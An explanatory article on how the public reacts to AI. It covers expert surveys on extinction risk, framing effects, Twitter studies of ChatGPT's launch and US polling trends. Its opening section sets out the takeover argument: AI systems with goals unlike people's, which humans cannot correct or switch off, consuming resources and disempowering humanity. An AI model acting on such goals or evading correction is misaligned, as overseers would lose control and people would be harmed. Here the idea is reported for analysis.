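# How the public reacts to AI: new users, extinction warnings and the credibility of safety concerns

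## What is being argued about, and how public reaction is measured

In November 2022 the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, an artificial intelligence (AI) program that answers typed questions in fluent prose. Hundreds of millions of people have since started using such tools for work, study and private life. The warning that AI could end humanity, which used to circulate among a few researchers and philosophers, has also reached front pages and opinion polls. Many people hold confident views about how using AI and hearing this warning interact, for example that users lose their fear of AI, or that talk of extinction makes every other safety concern look foolish. Checking such views against evidence requires some understanding of the extinction argument and a good deal of caution about the numbers.

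### The argument that AI could cause extinction

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, severe loss of humanity's control over its future. The usual case for counting AI among such risks runs roughly like this:

1. Companies will build AI systems that outperform people at nearly everything, including the work of building better AI.
2. The goals these systems pursue may differ from what people want, because developers shape them by training and cannot reliably check the result.
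3. People could not correct or switch off a system that far outmatches them, so they would lose control.
4. A system with other goals would use land, energy and materials that people need, and humanity would die out or lose its say for good.

The idea that AI could speed up its own development goes back to I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent machine" could help design more capable successors. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) explains that AI agents, human staff, automated tests and computing hardware can together form a self-improvement loop, without any single program rewriting its own code, so long as each round of improvement adds to the capacity for the next. It cautions that AI's growing share of research work does not by itself prove such a loop exists, and it treats a sustained, largely autonomous one as uncertain. Many people at the frontier labs, the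 companies that build the most capable models, take the possibility seriously. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of these companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that warns of capabilities accelerating beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. It asks the US government to support international work on tools for setting the pace.

The argument does not depend on an AI hating people. Sam Altman, now the head of OpenAI, once wrote that a more probable danger was an AI that "simply doesn't care about us much either way" and wipes people out while pursuing something else. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes this alongside the philosopher Nick Bostrom's observation that human bodies are made of useful atoms and that people depend on many more local resources to survive. It also quotes Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues on a slower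 version, in which several social systems drift away from human influence without any machine seizing power.

### How far the experts disagree

Much of what the public has heard about expert opinion comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues), an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. The survey team asked 1,321 of them how likely AI progress was to wipe out humanity or cause its "permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 5%, but the mean was 16.2% because a minority gave very high numbers. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, put the same question to AI models and, for comparison, calculated that the middle 90% of the human answers ran from 0% to 70%.

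Other respondents received slightly different versions of the question, and between 41% and 51% put the chance at 10% or more, depending on the version. The share was highest when the question named human inability to control AI as the cause. The researchers were also divided over the steps of the argument. One claim was that AI that does nearly all research would make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. The median respondent gave this an even chance of being broadly right. Of eleven traits that leading AI systems might have in 2043, the median respondent rated only one, taking actions to attain power, below an even chance.

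Estimates from outside the AI field are lower. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 forecasting study in which 88 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, gave a median probability of 0.38% for extinction through AI by 2100. The AI experts in that study gave 3%. Estimates vary even more between individuals. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists people's "p(doom)", the probability they give that AI destroys humanity, and the figures run from under 0.01% for the computer scientist Yann LeCun to 99.9% for another, Roman Yampolskiy. These figures are less reliable than they look. That list has Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work behind modern AI, at 10–20%, while *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, published a month later, has him at 50%. Some people also count only extinction as doom, while others include permanent loss of power.

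A different question to AI researchers produced very different results. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, surveyed AI researchers in the summer of 2024 and analysed 4,260 responses. They asked respondents to say in their own words what one thing worried them most. Only 3% named existential risk, and another 4% named alignment and control, that is, keeping AI in line with human values and under human direction. Malicious use (11%), misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) and jobs (7%) were all named more often. O'Donovan and colleagues see the 3% as a corrective to the field of AI safety, which they think concentrates on distant and speculative risks. They also criticise the 2023 survey for treating researchers as forecasters and leaving no room for other ways of describing the risks.

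The two results are compatible, though. A researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry most about fake news, which is already here. Together, the results suggest that a large share of AI researchers see extinction as a real possibility but few see it as their main concern.

Neither survey settles what the whole field thinks. The 2024 survey had a response rate of 7.6%, and the 2023 organisers heard from roughly one in seven of the 20,000 or so people they invited. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich declined to take part in the 2023 survey and objected to how its questions were framed. Grace and colleagues checked for bias and found that most groups of researchers had responded at similar rates. This is reassuring about seniority or country, but less so about opinion, since nobody knows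 how the people who didn't respond would have answered. In the *FAQ* from AI Impacts, which runs the 2023 survey, Grace replies that misunderstandings have led people to underrate the survey's methods.

The figures are also three years old, and the field has changed a great deal since. In November, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a newer survey favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems.

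### One survey, two headlines

Communication researchers use the word framing for the choice of which side of a subject to put forward. Extinction framing presents AI mainly as something that could kill everyone or end human control. Present-harm framing presents it mainly through harms already under way, such as bias, false information and lost jobs. The 2023 survey could have supplied a headline of either kind. Here are two invented ones:

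- Extinction framing: "Half of AI researchers see a one-in-ten chance that AI ends humanity"
- Present-harm framing: "Fake news tops AI researchers' list of worries"

Both headlines have a basis in the data. The extinction headline is slightly imprecise, since the question also covered permanent disempowerment. The other headline rests on a separate question, in which 86% of respondents said the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, a higher share than for any other scenario listed. An editor could equally have led with the 68% who thought good outcomes from advanced AI were more likely than bad ones. According to Scientific American, the headlines when the survey came out in January 2024 were all variations on a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. Critics of such coverage often raise the distraction objection, the claim that talk of extinction draws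 attention away from harms AI causes now.

In survey research, framing also has a narrower meaning: changing a question's wording in a way that affects the answers but not the substance of the question. Grace and colleagues tested this in their survey. They asked a random half of the respondents how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. They gave the other half fixed dates, such as 20 years ahead, and asked how likely the milestone was by then. The 50% point was 17 years away for the group that gave years and 34 for the group that gave probabilities. If the form of a question can double specialists' answers, a difference of a few points between two differently worded opinion polls is very weak evidence that opinion has shifted.

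### Who comes first, and what makes people look

In *Diffusion of Innovations* (1962), the sociologist Everett Rogers sorted people by how soon they take up something new. The first 2.5% are innovators, the next 13.5% are early adopters, the next 34% are the early majority, the 34% after that are the late majority, and the last 16% are laggards. Rogers found that early adopters tend to have more education and money than later ones, to cope better with uncertainty, and to be the people others ask for advice. In looser use, an early adopter is anyone among the first to use or discuss a new technology. The scheme describes who takes up a tool, and its percentages don't show whether people take up an alarming idea in the same order.

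The scheme does give a reason to be careful with averages. Suppose 100 enthusiasts rate a chatbot 8 out of 10 in its first month, and 300 less eager people then join them and rate it 5. The average drops from 8 to 5.75, even though no one has changed their mind. This is a composition effect, a change in a group's average caused by a change in who is in the group, and it can look exactly like disillusionment. Researchers can tell the two apart only if they follow the same people over time, or at least know who joined and when.

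Political scientists call an event that suddenly draws attention to an issue a focusing event. Thomas Birkland, who did much to develop the idea in the 1990s, defined such an event as sudden, fairly uncommon and harmful, and as one that the public and policymakers learn of at the same time. He studied disasters such as earthquakes and oil spills. After such an event, groups that had struggled to be heard can press their case. An open letter or a public resignation fits the definition only in part, because it is planned and leaves no visible damage, but the term is also used more loosely to include staged events that concentrate public attention on an issue. Attention is easier to win than agreement, so a story can lead the news for a week without changing opinion. If concern was already rising, a poll taken just after the event will show a higher figure even if the event had no effect.

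### What the measures can and cannot show

*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 publications on public attitudes to AI. Nearly 60% relied on surveys, 12.4% on survey experiments and 4.4% on social media data. The United States was the subject of 28.3%, three times the share of any other country. Almost none of the empirical work covered artificial general intelligence, the broadly capable AI that the extinction argument assumes. Direct evidence on how people react to extinction warnings is therefore mostly recent, and most of it is American or British.

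For a probability sample, pollsters choose respondents at random from the population, for example by dialling random telephone numbers or writing to random addresses. Because the selection is random, they can calculate the likely error. For a share *p* among *n* respondents, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), or 3 percentage points for 1,000 people who split evenly. The formula covers only error from random selection, not error from people refusing to answer or from leading questions.

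An opt-in panel consists of people who signed themselves up, and no such formula applies to its results. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, cites an opt-in poll in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When the Pew Research Center put the same question to its randomly recruited panel, 3% agreed. Self-selection can distort answers about extinction just as badly. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on people who chose to attend a Harvard event on the subject and answered nearly the same question as the researchers surveyed in 2023. Before the event, their median answer was in the 40–60% band, compared with the researchers' 5%. The paper lists other possible reasons for the gap, including a change in the wording and more than two years of AI progress, but the audience still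 can't be treated as representative of the public.

Even with a good sample, poll results depend on the answers offered. In June 2026, Pew asked Americans whether the growing use of AI made them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. 52% were mainly concerned, 9% were mainly excited, and 37% chose the middle answer. In March, Quinnipiac University had asked whether AI would do more harm or more good, without a middle answer, and 55% said harm while 34% said good. The negative shares are similar, but Quinnipiac's positive share is nearly four times Pew's. Mild optimists seem more likely than mild pessimists to choose a middle answer when there is one, but this is a guess, because feeling excited about AI is different from expecting it to do good. A better test would ask two random halves of one sample the same question, offering the middle answer to only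 one half.

Survey experiments use that kind of split. Researchers randomly assign respondents to read different texts, such as an extinction headline or one about biased software, and then ask everyone the same questions. Because chance alone decided who read what, the groups should differ only in the text, and a gap in their answers larger than chance would produce shows the text's effect. The comparison can be reasonably sound even on an opt-in panel, although neither group's average describes the country. The main weakness is that the setting is unrealistic. Participants read one message because someone asked them to, with no friend or rival newspaper to contradict it, and they usually answer minutes later, so the results are little evidence of what remains after a month.

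Sentiment analysis uses software to score large numbers of posts as positive, negative or neutral, either by counting emotional words or with a trained model. It catches reactions in the first days of an event, before pollsters have written their questions, but it can misread irony and sentences like "this thing is scary good". Even perfect scores would describe only the posts, and a few heavy users write a large share of those. Software also has trouble sorting text by topic. O'Donovan and colleagues tried a program on 3,718 written answers from the researchers in their study, found it unhelpful and coded the answers by hand.

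The crudest measure is the view count on the social network X, which rises when a post appears on a logged-in user's screen, whether or not the user reads it. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduced a September 2026 post by the AI researcher Jacob Coxon a day or two after it appeared, when it had 24.1 million views, 119,000 likes, 13,800 reposts and 1,320 replies. That is about one like for every 200 views and one reply for every 18,000. Likes, reposts and replies require the user to do something, though a reply may be furious and a repost may be mockery. The number of people shown the post must be smaller than 24.1 million, because the same person can be counted more than once, but nobody outside the company can tell how much smaller.

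## The launch of ChatGPT: who was enthusiastic first, and who came later

ChatGPT went online on 30 November 2022 as a free web page, and a million people signed up within five days. *Public Attitudes Toward ChatGPT on Twitter* (Koonchanok, Pan and Jang, 2023) cites an estimate of 100 million monthly users for January 2023, a number TikTok took nine months to reach. The record of those first weeks comes mainly from Twitter (now X), which then still let academics download posts in bulk.

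### Nine weeks on Twitter

Rauchfleisch, Suarez and colleagues (2025), in *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence*, treat the launch as a focusing event in the looser sense, which includes staged events like Apple's product presentations. Ng and Chow (2024), in *Powerful tool or too powerful?*, analysed 4.25 million English tweets and listed the most frequent phrases of each week. In the first few days these included "huge breakthrough", "good debugging companion" and "hallucinated chat room". In the second week, users tweeted about workout plans and meal plans and complained about bias. On 10 December a user announced a children's book made with AI, and many illustrators and writers were furious.

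Posting slowed from mid-December until the new year, then picked up in January with news of Microsoft's investment and of a paid version. By then the complaints included simple mistakes, religious bias and the use of outsourced Kenyan workers. In *ChatGPT in education*, Fütterer, Fischer and colleagues (2023) counted more than 550,000 tweets a day at the end of January, including replies in conversations about ChatGPT.

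Newspaper coverage took longer to build. Karanouh (2023), in *Mapping ChatGPT in Mainstream Media to Unravel Jobs and Diversity Challenges*, collected AI headlines from a hundred popular outlets, most of them American or European, and found 748 for December and 2,716 for February. Business news dominated, and up to late March the headlines contained the word "stock" 396 times and "job" 172 times.

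### What people praised and feared in the first week

Haque, Dharmadasa and colleagues (2022) took the earliest close look at these reactions in *I think this is the most disruptive technology*. They collected English tweets that mentioned ChatGPT between 5 and 7 December, leaving 10,732 after they removed duplicates. They used software to sort these into nine topics, based on which words tended to occur together. They also tried using software to classify sentiment but disliked the results, so they labelled 100 random tweets from each topic by hand, with two people reading each one.

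| Topic | Positive (%) | Negative (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Entertainment and creativity | 92 | 8 or fewer |
| Handling of language | 83 | 14 |
| Software development | 81 | 6 |
| Intelligence of the chatbot | 78 | 20 |
| Business | 75 | 5 |
| Careers and the future | 75 | 16 |
| Search engines | 54 | 15 |
| Education | 52 | 32 |
| Testing it with questions | 38 | 22 |

Programmers posted code that ChatGPT had written or repaired in seconds. Other people asked for jokes and pastiches, such as a scene from the sitcom *Friends* in the style of Shakespeare, and would-be founders had it draft pitches to investors. People who quizzed it to see what it could do were the least enthusiastic. They complained that it confidently gave wrong answers, and some pointed out that Stack Overflow, a forum where programmers help each other, had banned its answers for that reason. People discussing education worried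 that students would hand in essays they had not written and learn nothing. A few people expected programmers to lose their jobs, or feared that criminals and terrorists would find the tool useful. None of the nine topics was about extinction or loss of control, which became front-page news only with the open letters of 2023.

Haque and colleagues call the early response overwhelmingly positive. That is probably too strong, because they used the neutral label only for tweets that were mixed or unclear. Tweets that just shared an amusing answer seem to have counted as positive. In *ChatGPT*, Leiter, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used software to label 334,808 tweets posted from the launch to 9 February, and found that 30% were positive, 52% neutral and 18% negative. Much of the gap between the two studies comes from what each team meant by neutral, so comparing them doesn't show that enthusiasm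 had collapsed by February.

### How Rauchfleisch and colleagues sorted 1.6 million people

Haque's team found that people in software, academics and students were prominent among the first to post about ChatGPT. To find out when different groups joined the discussion and what opinions they held, Rauchfleisch and colleagues gathered 3,793,601 tweets by 1,606,270 users, posted between the launch and 1 February 2023. They used GPT-4o mini, also made by OpenAI, to determine three facts about each tweet.

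1. **Stance.** The model labelled each tweet as favourable to ChatGPT, neutral or unfavourable. To build the test, three people first labelled the same 500 tweets, and their agreement was 0.67 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On a fresh sample of 500, the model's label matched one author's in 87% of cases.
2. **Country.** The model read the location that users had typed into their profiles and found a country for 715,890 of them. Its reading of that field was right about 96% of the time. When the researchers looked at whole profiles, the country seemed right for 83%, since people joke about where they live or leave an old city in place.
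3. **Occupation.** The model turned profile descriptions into codes from the official US list of occupations, which worked for 493,946 users. Two authors checked 200 profiles, 66 of which had received a code, and by the strictest count 85% of those codes were reasonable.

The researchers then used O\*NET, an American database of jobs, to look up how much writing, programming and mathematics each occupation requires. A user's "writing skill" in this study is therefore the typical level for their job, so a programmer who also writes novels gets a programmer's score. For each country, the researchers used scores from Geert Hofstede, a Dutch social psychologist who rated national cultures on several dimensions. The main results cover only the 312,858 users, about a fifth of the total, who had usable information for both job and country.

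The first statistical model concerns stance. It is a multinomial logit, which estimates how the odds of one outcome against another change with each characteristic:

log(P(positive) / P(neutral)) = *a* + *b*₁ · writing + *b*₂ · programming + *b*₃ · mathematics + culture scores + occupation + country

A second equation does the same for negative versus neutral. The last two terms give each occupation and each country its own baseline, so that patterns in a few large groups are not mistaken for a general one.

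The second is a Cox model, which medical researchers use for the time until a patient relapses. Here the event is a user's first tweet about ChatGPT:

rate of first tweeting at time *t* = baseline(*t*) × exp(*c*₁ · writing + *c*₂ · programming + …)

The data include only people who had tweeted about ChatGPT by 1 February, so the model orders them by when they first did so.

### Programmers early, writers later and cooler

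Overall, 51.0% of the tweets were neutral and 30.6% positive, which leaves about 18% negative. About a fifth of the users had joined within 12 days. The table shows the models' coefficients converted to percentages. Each percentage is for a job that requires one more point of a skill, with the other skills and the culture scores unchanged.

| One point more of | Odds of a positive rather than a neutral tweet | Odds of a negative rather than a neutral tweet | Rate of first tweeting |
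|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 10% lower | no clear difference | 3% lower |
| Programming | no clear difference | no clear difference | 10% higher |
| Mathematics | 9% higher | 6% lower | no clear difference |

Statisticians, security analysts, programmers and web developers were among the first to tweet about ChatGPT. Programming scores run from 0 to 4.88, with a median of 1, and someone with the top score would start tweeting at a rate about 45% higher than someone with the median score. Writers, editors and technical writers came later. They posted fewer favourable tweets and more neutral ones than others, but were on average no more hostile.

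The earliest people and the most enthusiastic people overlapped less than Rauchfleisch and colleagues suggest when they summarise this as technical people arriving early and approving. In their figures, programming skills are associated with an early start but not with a more positive view, which is instead associated with mathematical skills. The main model shows no association between mathematical skills and an early start. Many jobs require both skills, so programmers as a group may still have been more positive than average.

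The researchers expected self-interest to explain the pattern, because ChatGPT helps people who code and competes with people who write for a living. But *Public Perception of Generative AI on Twitter* (Miyazaki, Murayama and colleagues, 2023) compared the mood of different occupations with published scores for how far AI overlaps with their work, and found that the more exposed occupations were more positive, the opposite of what we would expect if people mainly feared replacement. The correlation was 0.71 on one score, but it drops to 0.47 without illustrators, who were the most negative group by a wide margin. On a second score, the relationship was too weak to distinguish from chance. The illustrators' main complaint was that companies had trained image generators on their work without asking.

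The children's book brought that complaint into the ChatGPT debate. After a weekend with ChatGPT, the image generator Midjourney and other tools, the user proudly explained how to combine them to make an illustrated book. Writers, editors, art directors and illustrators responded angrily. One said a relative had recently earned about $3,000 for 70 illustrations and a cover, and asked what would become of people already so badly paid. Of the ten widely shared responses that Rauchfleisch and colleagues reprint, seven are about art or illustration, so some of the hostility they measured as directed at ChatGPT was directed at image generators.

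The episode also shows how easily a week's data can be skewed. For 12 to 18 December, Ng and Chow list five leading negative phrases, including "stolen artwork", "absolute minimal effort" and "get rich-quick scheme". All three appear almost word for word in a single response by a children's author and illustrator. Because Ng and Chow counted retweets, one popular tweet probably accounts for most of that week's apparent negative sentiment.

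### National culture

The models included three of Hofstede's cultural dimensions: individualism (how far people are expected to look after themselves rather than a wider group), uncertainty avoidance (discomfort with ambiguous situations) and power distance (acceptance of unequal power). Rauchfleisch and colleagues expected people in individualistic countries to join the discussion early and be favourable. Those countries did join early, with Sweden, Switzerland, Germany, the Netherlands and Britain among the first, while Pakistan, Brazil, Malaysia, South Africa, Thailand and Nigeria were late. But tweets from individualistic countries were less favourable. Going by the coefficients, the odds of a tweet being negative rather than neutral were about a third higher in a country that scored 50 points higher on the 100-point individualism scale.

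Higher uncertainty avoidance went with slightly fewer positive tweets and no clear delay. Power distance made no detectable difference to anything.

The researchers suggest that individualists saw a threat to their autonomy, creativity or jobs, but their data don't test this. An earlier American survey had found individualists more positive about AI. Both results can be true, since a country's average doesn't show much about how individuals within it differ. Leiter and colleagues found English tweets more positive than those in other languages. This need not contradict the country-level result, even though Britain and the United States score high on individualism, because language is a poor guide to country. India was the second-largest source of tweets in the Rauchfleisch data, and many Indians tweet in English.

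### Did the enthusiasts cool, or did cooler people arrive?

Several teams found that tweets became less positive during these weeks. Fütterer and colleagues report that almost all tweets were positive in the very first days and that the daily split then settled near 40% positive, 30% neutral and 30% negative. They used VADER, software that scores words from a fixed list. When Koonchanok and colleagues tested VADER on 1,000 hand-labelled tweets, it correctly identified only about half the tweets in each class on average, where guessing would get a third. It is therefore doubtful that the drop was so steep. Leiter and colleagues used a better program and found a much smaller decline, from 1.15 to 1.10 on a scale from 0 to 2. In their data, the positive share fell and the neutral share rose, while the negative share hardly changed.

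Rauchfleisch and colleagues have an explanation for the souring: the early enthusiasts did not change their minds, but more sceptical people joined in. This is the composition effect from the previous section. Some invented numbers show why it is hard to prove. Suppose 100 people post in the first week and 100 in the eighth, and the share of favourable tweets falls from 44% to 32%. At least two different stories fit:

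| | First week | Eighth week, if new people arrived | Eighth week, if minds changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmers | 80, of whom 50% favourable | 40, of whom 50% favourable | 80, of whom 35% favourable |
| Writers | 20, of whom 20% favourable | 60, of whom 20% favourable | 20, of whom 20% favourable |
| Everyone | 44% | 32% | 32% |

Knowing people's occupations helps to choose between these explanations, but it isn't enough. The 35% in the last column might mean that the original 80 programmers became less enthusiastic, or that half of them stopped tweeting and less impressed programmers took their place. Telling which happened requires comparing the same people's earlier and later tweets.

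The two main models don't test this. The first compares tweets by people in different jobs and countries, and the second compares arrival times. An extra model in the supplement to the July 2025 preprint comes closest. It relates the average stance of each user's tweets, from −1 to 1, to the day of their first tweet. The average is about 0.001 lower for each day that a user's first tweet came later. Over the nine weeks this adds up to between 0.06 and 0.13, a small difference on a two-point scale.

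That result would also appear if everybody had changed their mind. If all users, new and old, averaged 0.3 in December and 0.1 in January, someone who posted equally often in both months would average 0.2, while someone who started in January would average 0.1. The latecomers would look more sceptical only because all their tweets came from the more negative month. A single average per user therefore can't show whether later users were more sceptical or everyone became more sceptical over time. The supplement's other checks use a different measure of skill or type of model, and none follows users over time.

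Other findings in the paper are also hard to reconcile with the claim. The paper attributes the shift mainly to late arrivals in writing-heavy jobs. But people whose jobs scored one point higher in writing skill joined at a rate only 3% lower, so writing skill alone can't have changed the mix of speakers very much. Latecomers are also still less positive in the extra model, which holds writing skill constant. And people in individualistic countries joined early and were more negative, so later arrivals from elsewhere should have made the debate more positive.

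The claim may still be true. New people certainly joined in huge numbers, and Fütterer and colleagues also suspected that a more varied set of authors partly explained the change. But the claim is a plausible guess that Rauchfleisch and colleagues state as a finding, and they kept it in the abstract of the journal version.

A proper test would track individual users. *Political Honeymoon Effect on Social Media* (2022) did this with Japanese tweets about changes of prime minister, and found that mood shifted largely because one set of people replaced another. Rauchfleisch's team could do something similar with anyone who posted in both December and January. Users averaged 2.4 tweets each, so many would drop out, but the sample starts with 1.6 million people.

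Miyazaki and colleagues came closer to such a test. They took 3,000 users, 100 from each of 30 occupations, and compared their tweets about AI in general in the 60 days before and after each user first mentioned a generative AI tool. More of the users posted about AI afterwards, but the average sentiment didn't change. Three of the 30 occupations, including illustrators, became more positive, though one or two such results would be likely by chance. This fits the idea that people held on to their views, but the evidence is indirect because the tweets carried AI hashtags and were not specifically about ChatGPT, and because the set of users posting varied from day to day.

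Opinion may also have soured only briefly. Koonchanok and colleagues tracked tweets with the hashtag #ChatGPT into June 2023 and found that the negative share fell from 21.75% in December to 13.94%, while the positive share rose slightly, from 35.79% to 37.97%. This too may reflect a change in who was tweeting rather than a change in opinion, since users who decided that ChatGPT was useless had little reason to keep posting about it.

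These studies define "early" narrowly. Rauchfleisch and colleagues treat a user's first tweet about ChatGPT as the moment of adoption, but a first tweet is a poor measure of first use. An illustrator could denounce the children's book without ever having opened ChatGPT, and an office worker could use it every day for a month before tweeting about it. Even the latecomers in the data were early by any ordinary standard, since they had all tweeted about ChatGPT within nine weeks of its launch. The data also come only from Twitter, and the conversation was different on other platforms. *Cross-platform social dynamics* found that Facebook users talked most about education, that Instagram users paid particular attention to image generation, and that creative writing was a major subject on Reddit. None of these studies includes people who tried ChatGPT in December 2022 and told only their friends.

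## What happens to people's views after they start using AI

By early 2026 about half of American adults used AI chatbots, so pollsters could study ordinary users instead of the people who had tweeted about ChatGPT in its first weeks. They found that Americans were using AI more even though their opinion of it was poor and, on some questions, getting worse. This is puzzling, since products usually gain users because people like them.

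### More use, worse opinion

Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows the sharpest contrast. The telephone poll surveyed 1,397 adults in March 2026 and repeated several questions from April 2025.

| | April 2025 (%) | March 2026 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Have used AI to research a topic | 37 | 51 |
| Have used AI to analyse data | 17 | 27 |
| Have never used AI tools | 33 | 27 |
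| Expect more harm than good in their day-to-day lives | 44 | 55 |
| Expect more good than harm | 38 | 34 |
| Expect AI to reduce the number of jobs | 56 | 70 |
| Workers concerned that AI may make their own job obsolete | 21 | 30 |

The figures on use are slightly uncertain, because Quinnipiac University read out a different list of activities each year and the share giving no answer fell from 11% to 4%. But other pollsters also found growth. In NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026), the share who never use AI at work fell from 58% in April 2025 to 45% in November. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults in February, found that 49% used chatbots, up from 33% in 2024, though Pew had reworded the question.

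The share of people expecting harm from AI rose by 11 points, while the share expecting good fell by only 4, a drop that chance alone could produce between two polls of about this size. The share with no opinion fell from 18% to 11%. Much of the rise in pessimism may therefore have come from undecided people making up their minds against AI, with rather few optimists changing their views.

Pew Research Center's figures also suggest that views of AI soured at a different time. The table compares Pew's yearly results on concern and excitement about AI with the share of adults who told Pew they had used ChatGPT, which Gottfried and colleagues report.

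| | More concerned than excited (%) | Equally both (%) | More excited than concerned (%) | Use ChatGPT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37 | 45 | 18 | not yet released |
| 2022 | 38 | 46 | 15 | not asked |
| 2023 | 52 | 36 | 10 | 18 |
| 2024 | 51 | 38 | 11 | 23 |
| 2025 | 50 | 38 | 10 | 34 |
| 2026 | 52 | 37 | 9 | 44 |

Concern jumped by 14 points between Pew's 2022 and 2023 surveys, when few people had used ChatGPT. It then hardly moved for three years while use more than doubled. Pew changed its wording twice, but neither change can account for the 2023 jump. In 2021 it opened with a short definition and asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs", and in 2026 it changed the ChatGPT question.

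Pew and Quinnipiac may both be right about whether opinion got worse in 2025 and 2026, because they ask different questions. Pew asks whether people feel more concern or more excitement, and someone who was mainly concerned in 2023 gives the same answer in 2026 even if mild unease has become dread. Quinnipiac asks what AI will do to people's daily lives, and a fair number of people had no view on that until recently.

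The overall level of opinion is clearer than the trend. Roser compared five American surveys from 2026, all with probability samples, and found more negative than positive answers in every one. Gallup surveyed 3,270 adults in May and, like Pew, offered a middle answer and found that 9% were positive. The most recent of the five is an October poll of 2,545 adults by Ipsos (2026). In ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026), 57% call AI bad for society and 42% call it good.

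These surveys also avoid the composition effect that made the Twitter data hard to interpret. The adult population barely changes from one year to the next, so changes in its makeup can't produce a jump of 11 or 14 points. Many people must have changed their minds or formed a view for the first time.

### Who is more positive

Navigator Research found that Americans who use AI daily or weekly are far more favourable to it than those who don't. We might expect the opposite if using AI made people dislike it. Quinnipiac University did not break down its answers by use, but its figures for different groups of people suggest a similar pattern.

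| | Workers who use AI in their job (%) | Expect more good in daily life (%) | Expect more harm (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-collar workers | 49 | 43 | 50 |
| Blue-collar workers | 18 | 32 | 59 |
| Household income above $200,000 | 62 | 52 | 41 |
| Household income below $50,000 | 11 | 26 | 60 |

Of these four groups, only the richest expects more good than harm. Even white-collar workers, about half of whom use AI in their jobs, lean towards expecting more harm.

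A gap in opinion between users and non-users doesn't show that using AI improves people's views, because people who already like AI are more likely to try it. Employers also give AI to office staff first, and a family earning $200,000 a year has less to fear from a bad job market.

Comparisons by age give the opposite result. According to the Pew Research Center, 63% of adults under 50 use chatbots, compared with about four in ten of those aged 50 to 64 and even fewer of those over 64. Yet 48% of adults under 30 expect AI to harm society over the next 20 years, compared with 37% of those over 50. Pew's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that 55% of under-30s were mainly concerned about AI in June, the first time a majority had been. Tamilla Triantoro, a business professor at Quinnipiac, concluded from similar figures that fluency with AI and optimism about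 work are moving in opposite directions.

That pattern across generations may not hold for individuals. Young people who use AI every day could be more optimistic about it than young people who avoid it, while both groups are more pessimistic than their grandparents for reasons unrelated to their use of AI. The job market is an obvious possibility. In Quinnipiac's poll, 81% of Generation Z (born 1997 to 2008) expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, compared with 66% of baby boomers, many of whom have retired.

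### Does knowing more make people keener?

Quinnipiac also asked people how much they feel they know about AI.

| Self-rated knowledge | Expect more good in daily life (%) | Expect more harm (%) | Very excited (%) | Very concerned (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A great deal | 40 | 54 | 12 | 50 |
| A good amount | 40 | 53 | 7 | 39 |
| Just some | 33 | 55 | 4 | 35 |
| Hardly anything | 22 | 61 | 3 | 31 |

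People who say they know a great deal about AI are the most likely to be very excited about it and the most likely to be very concerned. Pew's results don't show this because respondents have to weigh one feeling against the other. People who say they know hardly anything about AI are the most pessimistic about its effect on their daily lives but the least likely to be very concerned. Perhaps they expect AI to be a nuisance rather than a catastrophe.

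The marketing researchers Stephanie Tully, Chiara Longoni and Gil Appel found in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (2025) that people who understood AI less were typically more willing to use it. They think this is because AI seems magical to people who don't know how it works, especially when it does something that seems to require human qualities, such as writing a poem. People's views of how capable, ethical or dangerous AI is did not explain the link.

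This seems to contradict Quinnipiac's table, where the people who rate their own knowledge lowest are the least favourable. But someone who chats with an AI every day may feel like an expert without knowing how it works. Willingness to use AI is also different from approval of it, since a person can enjoy a chatbot's poems and still expect AI to do more harm than good.

### Studies that follow the same people

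Few researchers have questioned the same people before and after they started using AI, and the samples are small.

Shoghli, Banani Ardecani and Mohamadi Hezaveh (2026), in *Persona Migration and Expectation Recalibration in Generative AI Adoption*, studied a 2025 trial at North Carolina's transportation department. About 175 employees got access to Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into Word, Outlook and other office programs. They answered one survey before any training and another in the eighth and final week. The analysis covers 124 people who completed both surveys and didn't give the same answer to every question. Of these, 81% started with little or no experience of Copilot.

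Their worries changed a good deal. The paper gives the figures separately for people whose overall view of Copilot worsened (21) and everyone else (103), and combining the two groups gives these approximate totals:

| Concern | Before (%) | After eight weeks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 74 | 44 |
| Privacy and data | 56 | 23 |
| Jobs and skills | 18 | 44 |
| No concerns | 18 | 39 |

Worries about the software shrank, while worries about how it might affect people's work more than doubled. The rise was steepest among the 21 staff who had become less positive about Copilot. One of them had named jobs or skills as a concern beforehand, and ten did so afterwards. This category covers relying on AI too much and losing the habit of thinking critically, as well as fear of losing one's job. But the share of staff with no concerns at all also doubled.

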